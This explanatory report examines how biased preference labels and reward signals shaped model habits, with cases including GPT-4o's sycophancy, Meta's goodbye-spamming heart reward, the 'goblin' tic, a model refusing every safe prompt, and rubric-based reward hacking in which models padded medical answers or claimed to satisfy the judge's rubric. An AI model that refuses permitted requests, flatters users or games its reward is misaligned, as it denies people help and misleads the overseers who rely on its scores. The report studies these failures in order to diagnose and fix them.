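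*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. The researchers present this as an example of annotators filling gaps in their instructions from their own experience. They found the flaw in the labels and don't report that a trained model learned it.

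Their other example began with a model that, after the first round of reinforcement learning, refused every safe prompt in the test set and got a perfect score for safety. OpenAI had asked annotators to sample four answers to each prompt and score them from 1 to 7. Some prompts were dangerous and called for a refusal, while others only sounded dangerous and called for an answer.

The cause was in the response pool. The guidelines told annotators to collect diverse answers but did not say how many safe prompts should have a refusal among their four responses, and only a third did. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The reward model gave refusals of safe prompts almost the same score as helpful answers, although safety data made up only 1% of its training set. The annotators could have scored every response correctly. Neither timid annotators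 nor a strict policy was to blame, although an outsider would most likely have inferred one or the other.

To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the poorer answers to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything, which is good evidence for the diagnosis because they had changed the data in one known way. But the repair was incomplete. When team members judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them, the repaired model complied with 84.7% of safe prompts, compared with 98.1% for a model trained without any safety data. A third model, which got its safety reward directly from written rules applied by a language model, complied with 97.0%, though it gave slightly more unsafe answers than the repaired one.

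### Reactions from users

Users who click a thumbs-up, like voters on compar:IA, have no guidelines to follow. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

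OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, its longer post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the update had combined work on user feedback, memory and fresher data, and had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It thought the clicks had probably increased the shift towards flattery, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

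Changing the weights on reward signals can change what a model learns, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by half a point on the main signal and raises it by one point on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has less than half the weight of the main one, flattery lowers the total reward. Above half, it raises the total, and training will push the model towards flattery. Users' clicks would be the same in both cases, so a developer who blamed only the users would miss the effect of the chosen weight.

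OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured flattery, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on them whether or not it flatters users, so the trial was a poor check on this reward.

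Restoring the old version removed the behaviour, but it also undid every change at once. OpenAI has not published a comparison that removes only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. That signal may plausibly have contributed to the behaviour, but nobody outside the company can estimate how much.

OpenAI has since tried to catch new habits before release by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an existing model, had a candidate model write the next reply, and searched the replies for unfamiliar faults. Applied in retrospect, this method would have exposed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward gaming that appeared in GPT-5.1. It was less good at predicting frequency, forecasting 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 when the real rate was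 35.2. A replay also does not identify which reward caused the faults it finds.

Meta came closer to isolating the effect of user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that people can leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts. Then they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

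| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, typically when the user had typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, replies that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, and the researchers noticed that people tend to leave one as they end a conversation. A heart on a farewell may well be thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model learned only that farewells and hearts went together.

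Because the three versions differed in only one setting, this is good evidence that the reward for hearts caused the goodbyes. It is weaker evidence about which messages shaped the reward model, since the team did not remove the farewells and retrain it. To fix the problem, they used the smaller weight, at which they saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" was still nearly three times as common as in the baseline. They suggested rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but left that for later work.

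The heart reward model also penalised proper refusals, because users rarely like being turned down. The team used a safety classifier to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only marginally. They had more success controlling length. Before training, they made sure that the reward model's scores depended little on length, and the trained models' answers stayed within 2% of the baseline length.

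### The goblin investigation

The most detailed public account of a developer tracing a habit is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overly familiar in tone, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue them until GPT-5.4, when such mentions became much more common.

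This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions of goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The habit had grown from one release to the next, which made the researchers suspect the training, although the instruction to be playful might have been enough to produce odd metaphors. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers a model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they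 audited.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that certain tasks produce both more goblins and higher scores, but the answers can still differ in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have earned the higher reward. Counterfactual pairs, identical except for a plainer word in place of "goblin", would separate the two effects. OpenAI's post doesn't report such a test, the number of datasets, the size of the difference in reward, or whether people or a model supplied the judgements behind the Nerdy reward.

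The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had spread from answers given with the instructions to answers given without them. It also described a feedback loop that could have made this worse. The reward favours a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for SFT, and the next model starts out with the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

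OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the withdrawal, which was likely whatever the cause, because most of them came from that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the source, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and went on to other animals, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Testing the repair would require a model trained from the start without the reward and the contaminated examples, and OpenAI's account does not report on one.

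The diagnosis depended on the habit being concentrated in one place. A model's training combines many rewards and datasets, and a habit that appears equally everywhere could come from any of them. The Nerdy personality had a reward of its own, so the cluster pointed to a short list of suspects, and the rest of ChatGPT's traffic served as a comparison group. The word itself helped as well. It is easy to count, and almost no question needs it, so a good answer is no more likely to contain a goblin than a bad one. (Researchers have since planted goblins in training data on purpose, to test methods of tracing.)

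Length is harder to trace than the goblins because long answers occur in every setting, every reward signal has some connection with length, and many answers are long for good reasons. It also mattered when the goblins were noticed. Someone who first saw them in GPT-5.5 would have had no Nerdy personality to compare with, and might have traced them only as far as the SFT examples, which came later in the chain of causes.

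### Rubrics that reward the wrong thing

For open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, some developers now replace preference pairs with rubrics. Each prompt gets its own list of criteria, a language model checks which ones an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This should make habits easier to trace, because the rubric records the reasons for a reward, while annotators usually don't write down theirs.

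In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The rubrics came from an automated collection and a language model checked the answers against them, so the reward involved no human annotators. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones.

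Three leading models from different companies then compared the trained model's medical answers with the untrained model's. When they judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Because the judges were the same both times, careless judging can't explain the reversal, and the rubric is the most likely cause.

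The researchers sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what they reward. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one, "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". Only 8.6% of the weight went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. A rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine for facts to include and one for avoiding errors. An extra paragraph that covers two more of the facts but introduces a mistake gains 0.2 and loses 0.1, so it raises the score. The next such paragraph raises it too, while facts remain to be covered and if the error criterion can only fail once.

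The training results fit this account. The share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues call the evidence correlational. They ran each configuration only once and did not change the weights and train again to see whether the padding disappeared. Rubrics written by people may have a milder version of this imbalance. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria come from physicians, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight.

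A habit can also reveal criteria that are hard to check. When a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge, the reward kept rising while the three stronger models' assessments levelled off. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited the medical model with meeting, the share that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. In about a third of the wrongly credited criteria, the judge had accepted an answer that met only one of two parts, although its instructions said to require every part. A stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but the different kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that splitting such criteria in two would help with either judge, though the paper did not try it.

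*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical consultations, across two model sizes and several training runs. Coverage of the desired content rose by 5 points, while appropriateness, measured on criteria kept out of training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The paper attributes the fall to adding up the criteria, which lets extra content make up for content that shouldn't be there. One of its comparisons supports this explanation, because a different method of exploring possible answers led to an equally large fall when the reward was left unchanged.

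Some models learn to include claims aimed at the judge in their answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answer satisfied the rubric when the derivation or explanation that the question asked for was missing, and the judge could still give it high marks. At one point in training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. The researchers had a judge regrade suspicious answers with instructions not to reward such claims alone. That places the fault in how the judge applied the criteria, which may themselves have been sensible.

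Developers have tried several repairs. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu, a system for writing research reports, checks for new exploits during training and adds criteria that penalise them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the criteria unchanged but applies a random selection of them at each step, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that methods of this kind act during training and leave the faulty rubric in place, and it repairs the rubric beforehand. This objection applies more to random selection than to DR Tulu, which does rewrite its criteria. Repairing a rubric in advance also requires someone to foresee the exploit, and in most of these cases nobody knew a criterion was faulty until a model had exploited it.

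### How much the diagnoses prove

The cases differ mainly in whether anyone changed the suspected cause and looked at the habit again.

| Habit | Suspected cause | Main evidence | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's hedging | Instruction to reward humility | Researchers' judgement | Not tried |
| GPT-4's refusals of harmless requests | Vague instructions | Researchers' judgement | Better in examples, cause not isolated |
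| Refusal of every safe prompt | Too few bad refusals in the response pool | Corrected data, new training run | Much better, some excess refusals left |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Thumbs signal and other changes | Timing of the update | Rollback worked, cause not isolated |
| Meta's goodbyes | Reward for hearts | Three weights compared | Fewer goodbyes at the smaller weight |
| Goblins | Nerdy reward | Clustering, same-task comparison | No result for a model trained after the repair |
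| Padded medical answers | Rubrics that mostly reward presence | Judging with and without the rubric | Reweighting not tried |

Only the refusals and the goodbyes meet that standard. In the other cases, the developers' judgement is still some evidence, since they know what they asked for and what they changed. But long guidelines contain a phrase to fit almost any habit. The InstructGPT team told annotators to reward humility, which fits the model's hedging. If the model had been blunt and overconfident, the team could as easily have pointed to their published advice against rambling. To show that a phrase caused the hedging, a developer could have annotators label the same few hundred pairs with and without that phrase in the guidelines, then compare how often the hedged answer wins. This would cost far less than retraining a model, but none of these accounts reports doing it.

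The published cases are also a biased sample. Companies write about habits that the public has noticed or that their researchers managed to explain, and they rarely publish investigations that found nothing. Even in this favourable sample, developers seldom concluded that annotators had judged badly. The clearest exception is the suicide hotline case, where annotators were filling a gap in the instructions.

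## How a small bias in the labels grows, and how far the process can be run backwards

In public datasets, the labels usually favour a habit by a few percentage points, while trained models show the habit far more strongly. Part of this gap arises because training can turn a slight difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. For an idealised version of RLHF, a short formula gives the size of this effect. Researchers can solve it for the reward to work back from a model's habits to its labels, but this requires training details that developers rarely publish.

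### From reward to behaviour

RLHF looks for a policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from the base policy. For a prompt x, it maximises

(average of r(x, y) under π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Since r equals (1/β) · log e^(βr), the two terms combine into

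−(1/β) · (average under π of log[π(y|x) / (π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y)))])

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one and changes the whole expression only by a constant. The rest is then a KL divergence with a minus sign, which is largest when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

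For any two answers, training therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e raised to β times the difference in reward. The WebGPT annotators' slight preference for longer answers corresponds to a reward difference of 0.23. With β at 25, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the ratio of a longer answer's probability to a shorter one's would grow about 300-fold. Real training changes the ratio much less, because the optimiser takes a limited number of steps and can't adjust each answer's probability separately.

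Suppose that when a user states a false belief, the base policy agrees with it in 30% of its answers, and that annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and so do all correcting ones, then the reward gap (the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones) is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by e^(0.20β). Before training, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 1 they rise to 0.52, so the model agrees 34% of the time. With the same annotator preference, it agrees 54% of the time at β = 5 and 76% at β = 10.

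This 55% preference would look even smaller in a table of chosen and rejected answers. If the base policy wrote both answers in every pair, only 42% of pairs would contain one answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. About 32% of chosen answers would agree with the user, compared with 28% of rejected ones. The labels that Cheng and colleagues studied favoured validating answers to requests for advice by a similar margin of five percentage points. If the two answers in each pair were independent, the validating answer was also chosen in about 55% of mixed pairs. A 55% preference could therefore produce a strong habit, given enough training pressure.

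### What decides whether a habit grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the formula to work out when training makes a model flatter users more. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for any other. Averaging g under the trained policy and subtracting its average under the base policy gives

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

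The covariance is over the base policy's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr) than the others. For a yes-or-no feature like this one, the right-hand side becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base policy's rate of agreement, m₁ is the mean of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the mean among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base policy almost always corrects the user. If the base policy had agreed only 1% of the time in the worked example, agreement would reach 2.7% at β = 5 and 7% at β = 10. The same labels could therefore produce much more flattery on subjects where the base policy is unsure of the facts.

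When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the direction of the change depends only on the reward gap. According to Shapira and colleagues, only labels on mixed pairs, with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, can make this gap positive. Comparing two agreeing answers can raise one above the other, but it can't move agreeing answers as a group relative to corrections.

They measure labelling bias by taking the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, then averaging over the pairs. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this average equals the reward gap. They conjecture that the average is higher when people label answers to their own prompts.

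Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, perhaps because it is embarrassingly servile, wins only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many slight wins. The reward gap is therefore negative, so very gentle training makes the model agree slightly less.

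Above a tilt strength of about 0.1, the direction reverses. The servile answers can lose no more than the small share they started with, while the popular ones keep gaining, so agreement rises from 30% to 75% at β = 5. The example combines two counterexamples from the paper. Counting wins gives the wrong prediction for gentle training, while looking only at the average reward does so for anything stronger.

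Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The paper gives an example with four answers in which the bias measure is clearly positive (0.32) but the best-fitting rewards have a slightly negative gap (−0.07). Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap must be positive if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. For a 55% preference, with all the probabilities between 10% and 90%, the guarantee holds only if that error is below 1.8 percentage points. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about biases as small as those in public data, although the gap may still be positive.

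### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The prompts were factual questions from Sharma and colleagues, with either a tentative suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then compared the two sets' average scores.

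The gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. Positive gaps were slightly more common after a challenge than after a suggestion, and about equally common in all three reward models.

The researchers next sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a supervised Llama 3 model, drawing N answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. A version of the same model tuned by reinforcement learning also agreed more often than the supervised version.

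This result follows partly from the design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It wasn't guaranteed, since different models wrote the answers for the two steps, and the first set came from explicit instructions to agree or correct. But an instruction to support the user probably also makes an answer more encouraging and less hedged, and the team didn't control for length or tone, so some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for style.

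The experiment tests only the step from reward to behaviour. The team did not examine the human comparisons behind the reward models, so the positive gaps could come from biased annotators or from the reward models' own mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a way to stop training from increasing flattery. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

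λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the worked example, λ equals the reward gap of 0.20 at every tilt strength, and agreement stays at 30%. This penalty produces the policy closest to ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. A simpler version uses one value of λ for all prompts with a false belief.

The researchers did not train a model with this penalty, so they can't say how much of RLHF's other benefits it would preserve. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced flattery under best-of-N selection. Training with the penalty would require a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, including agreement by selective framing, and the model could learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. The penalty also doesn't reduce the base policy's flattery, so a model that started at 30% would stay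 at 30%.

### Running the formula backwards

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + (1/β) · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two of those answers are compared. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this identity in 2023. They put the first term, which researchers call the implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) write the implicit reward as β · log(π/π_ref), where β is the inverse of the tilt strength and π_ref is the base policy.

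Anyone who knows β and can compute an answer's probability under both policies can therefore find its implicit reward. Without β, they can find only the product of β and the reward. Suppose an outsider learns that agreement rose from 30% to 54%. The odds grew by a factor of about 2.7, so β times the reward gap is about 1, but many pairs of values give that product.

| Tilt strength (β) | Reward gap | Agreeing answer chosen in mixed pairs |
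|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 50.5% |

Annotators who choose agreement 73% of the time clearly favour it, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough to show that. A rate of 50.5% is so close to an even split that telling the two apart would take about 40,000 mixed pairs. With a bias that small, a developer who rechecked a few hundred labels would find nothing wrong, and replacing the annotators would probably not help.

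The base policy matters just as much. If it had agreed with users 50% of the time instead of 30%, a rise to 54% at β = 5 would imply that annotators chose agreement in only 50.8% of mixed pairs. If it had already agreed 54% of the time, the habit would be no evidence of biased labels. Claude 2, for example, already flattered users before its reinforcement learning began.

To infer the annotators' preference from the reward, an outsider also needs to know what was in the response pool. The calculation assumes that annotators saw mixed pairs and that the answers in each pair did not differ in any other way that mattered. If the agreeing answers were also better written, a 55% preference for them may be a preference for good writing. If the pool had no mixed pairs, the reward gap comes from the reward model's extrapolation to a comparison that no annotator made. For example, Zhang and colleagues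 found that a reward model trained without any bold text still favoured it.

Some methods hide the size of the bias almost completely. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of the answers, not how far apart their scores are. In the worked example, the best of eight answers agrees with the user whenever at least one does, which happens 94% of the time. That rate is the same whether annotators preferred agreement 51% or 99% of the time. Real rewards also vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so some trace of the bias's size would remain, but recovering it would require knowing how much the rewards vary.

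Outsiders can get both the tuned model and the version it started from for some open models, and Shapira and colleagues used such a pair. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release their base policies, and their models go through several rounds of training with different rewards. Even with the right base policy, the formula would give one combined reward for all those rounds.

### Attempts to recover the reward

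Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers studied it in robotics and control long before applying it to chatbots. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data.

If an agent always takes the best available action, its behaviour shows which actions are best but leaves their rewards largely undetermined. If it also takes worse actions, with probabilities that depend exponentially on their value, its behaviour reveals much more about the rewards. When β is known, the rewards that fit the behaviour differ mainly by shifts between earlier and later steps that don't affect any choice. For a chatbot that gets one score for a whole answer, this difference is the unknown constant for each prompt in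 the formula above. The theory therefore supports the simple rearrangement, but it also assumes that β is known.

Skalse and colleagues find a similar pattern for preference labels, where inconsistent choices can be more informative than consistent ones. If annotators always picked the better answer, their choices would show only how the answers rank. If they make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, their choices also show the size of the gap, since a 73% preference indicates a larger gap than a 55% preference. This conclusion depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes. It would not hold for annotators who skim and always pick the longer answer, and the researchers warn that people rarely behave as models of their choices assume.

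In an early attempt with language models, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used a known reward, a toxicity classifier, to tune two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language. They then trained a new reward model to score non-toxic answers from the tuned model higher than toxic ones from the base model.

The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. They also worked as training signals. The smaller base model had a 12.4% chance of producing a toxic continuation on a standard test. Training with the original reward reduced this to 6.7%, and training with the recovered reward to 6.2%.

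This is weaker evidence of recovery than it appears. The researchers sorted the pairs by toxicity before applying the method, so it could not have revealed that the training had targeted toxicity. The larger model's original training also barely changed its behaviour, lowering the chance of a toxic continuation from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet the reward recovered from it was more accurate than the smaller model's. Much of that accuracy probably came from the sorted examples rather than from the tuned model's behaviour.

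The experiment also shows that different rewards can fit the same data. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward model recovered for the smaller model after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these versions classified comments about equally well but scored them differently, with some mainly punishing toxic comments and others mainly rewarding harmless ones. The researchers regard this variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences. That seems wrong in this case, because the true reward was a single classifier and the variety shows that the method couldn't fully determine it.

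Later methods address parts of this problem. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single one. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates and can identify prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on preference pairs that the recovered reward ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

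*IR³* (2026) works without sorting answers by a known goal. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the tuned model with several from the base model and trains a reward model to identify the tuned model's answer. In the ideal case, the reward model's score is the log-ratio in the backward formula, so the method could in principle detect a habit nobody had thought of. But the log-ratio still combines the tilt strength and the reward in one number, and *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy.

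### Correlated features and training on ties

The worked example treated agreement as unrelated to quality, but in real data unwanted features often occur with good ones. Longer answers, for example, tend to be more detailed. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study what DPO learns from such data. They divide an answer's features into causal ones, which make it better, and spurious ones, which don't.

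Their main result concerns a simplified model that gives each feature a weight and moves only slightly from the base policy. With unlimited data, training changes the weights by

w = 2β · Σ⁻¹ · μ

Here β is the tilt strength (the paper uses its inverse). The vector μ holds the average difference in each feature between chosen and rejected answers, and the matrix Σ records how large these differences are and how they vary together. A spurious feature can gain weight because it is more common in chosen answers, which the researchers call mean spurious bias. It can also gain weight from a causal feature that it varies together with, which they call correlation leakage.

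With one feature of each kind, say quality and length, the formula is easy to work through. If both are scaled so that the average squared difference is 1, the weight on length is proportional to

μ_length − ρ · μ_quality

where ρ is the correlation between the two differences. Suppose chosen answers are better by 0.8 on average and ρ is 0.5. If they are also longer by 0.5, length gets a positive weight. If they are no longer than the rejected answers, its weight is negative, and the model learns to favour short answers. If they are longer by exactly 0.4, the two channels cancel and length gets no weight.

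Good annotators would ideally produce that cancellation. If they judge only quality, and differences in length rise on average in proportion to differences in quality, the chosen answers will be longer by exactly 0.4. The theorem allows for this by stating that spurious weights are nonzero "generically". A companion post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, omits that qualification and states that such weights appear even when the labels match true quality perfectly. By the researchers' own formula, that claim needs an exception for cases like this one.

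The exception may be rare in practice, because models can't measure quality perfectly. A model that can measure length exactly but quality only roughly will use length as a partial substitute for quality, even if the labels are accurate. This may partly explain why WebGPT's reward model learned little besides length.

More labels of the same kind don't remove the weight, because the weight depends on the averages in the data, not on the number of pairs. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated preferences, then tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

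The proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and randomly labels one answer in each pair as chosen. Suppose a model scores the longer answer in a tie one point higher. Its loss is 0.31 when the random label favours the longer answer and 1.31 when it favours the shorter one, or 0.81 on average. Equal scores would give 0.69 either way, so training reduces the difference. The causal features are the same in both answers, so the ties don't directly change the weights on those features.

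In the simplified model, if ties vary in length as much as ordinary pairs do, making them a quarter of the data reduces the weight on length to at most 75% of its former value. If the average squared difference in length is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the limit falls to 38%. In the neural network test, the same share of ties raised accuracy to about 70% when the correlation was reversed.

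The researchers also tried the method on Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, which had to choose between two hotels. A formula based on factors such as price, distance and rating, rather than people, determined which hotel was labelled better. During training, irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated almost perfectly with a hotel's true value. The researchers then removed or reversed the correlation.

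| Accuracy in choosing the better hotel | Correlation as in training | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so extra data can't explain why the second kind helped more. But the test is artificial, and Moya and colleagues leave trials on natural preference data for later. In real data, someone has to judge that two answers are equally good, though near-ties also work.

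Tie training doesn't correct wrong labels in the ordinary pairs. In the comments on the companion post, a reader asks about annotators who reward answers that only look good at a glance. The researchers reply that the method can't improve on the most careful judgement available, but that ties chosen with that much care would reduce the weight on what looks good to a hasty judge. If the people who choose the ties also favour long answers, they may call a long, weaker answer equal to a short, better one, and those ties would preserve some of the bias.

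The implicit reward can help in choosing ties. *Selective Tie Learning* shows that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same implicit reward, and that in the simplified model the most useful ties, on average, are those with the largest difference in implicit reward. Across several kinds of model, including language models, ties selected this way reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number chosen at random. For a counterfactual pair, the difference in implicit reward directly measures how much preference training has made the model favour the feature, whatever the cause.

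## Describing what a preference dataset rewards

Working back from a trained model to its preference data requires the model's base policy and tilt strength, which outsiders rarely have. Anyone who has the preference data can look for patterns in the labels directly. Sharma and colleagues did this for hh-rlhf with 23 features chosen in advance, but that approach can't find a preference nobody thought to list. In newer methods, a model proposes the features from the data.

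### From two answers to a named feature

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method called WIMHF. First, a standard OpenAI model converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one list from the other to capture how the answers differ, but the individual numbers in the result have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that re-expresses a vector as a few active features, turns the result into 32 values, of which only about four on average are nonzero for a given pair. A value is positive if answer A has more of the feature and negative if answer B does.

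In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of what sets the answers apart. A smaller model then uses the description to judge which answer has more of the feature in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description if these judgements correlate significantly with the SAE's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass. The test is lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs. The mean correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough labels, and the researchers advise users to read the underlying pairs too.

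The third step relates each feature to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Including ℓ holds length constant, as in LMSYS's style control.

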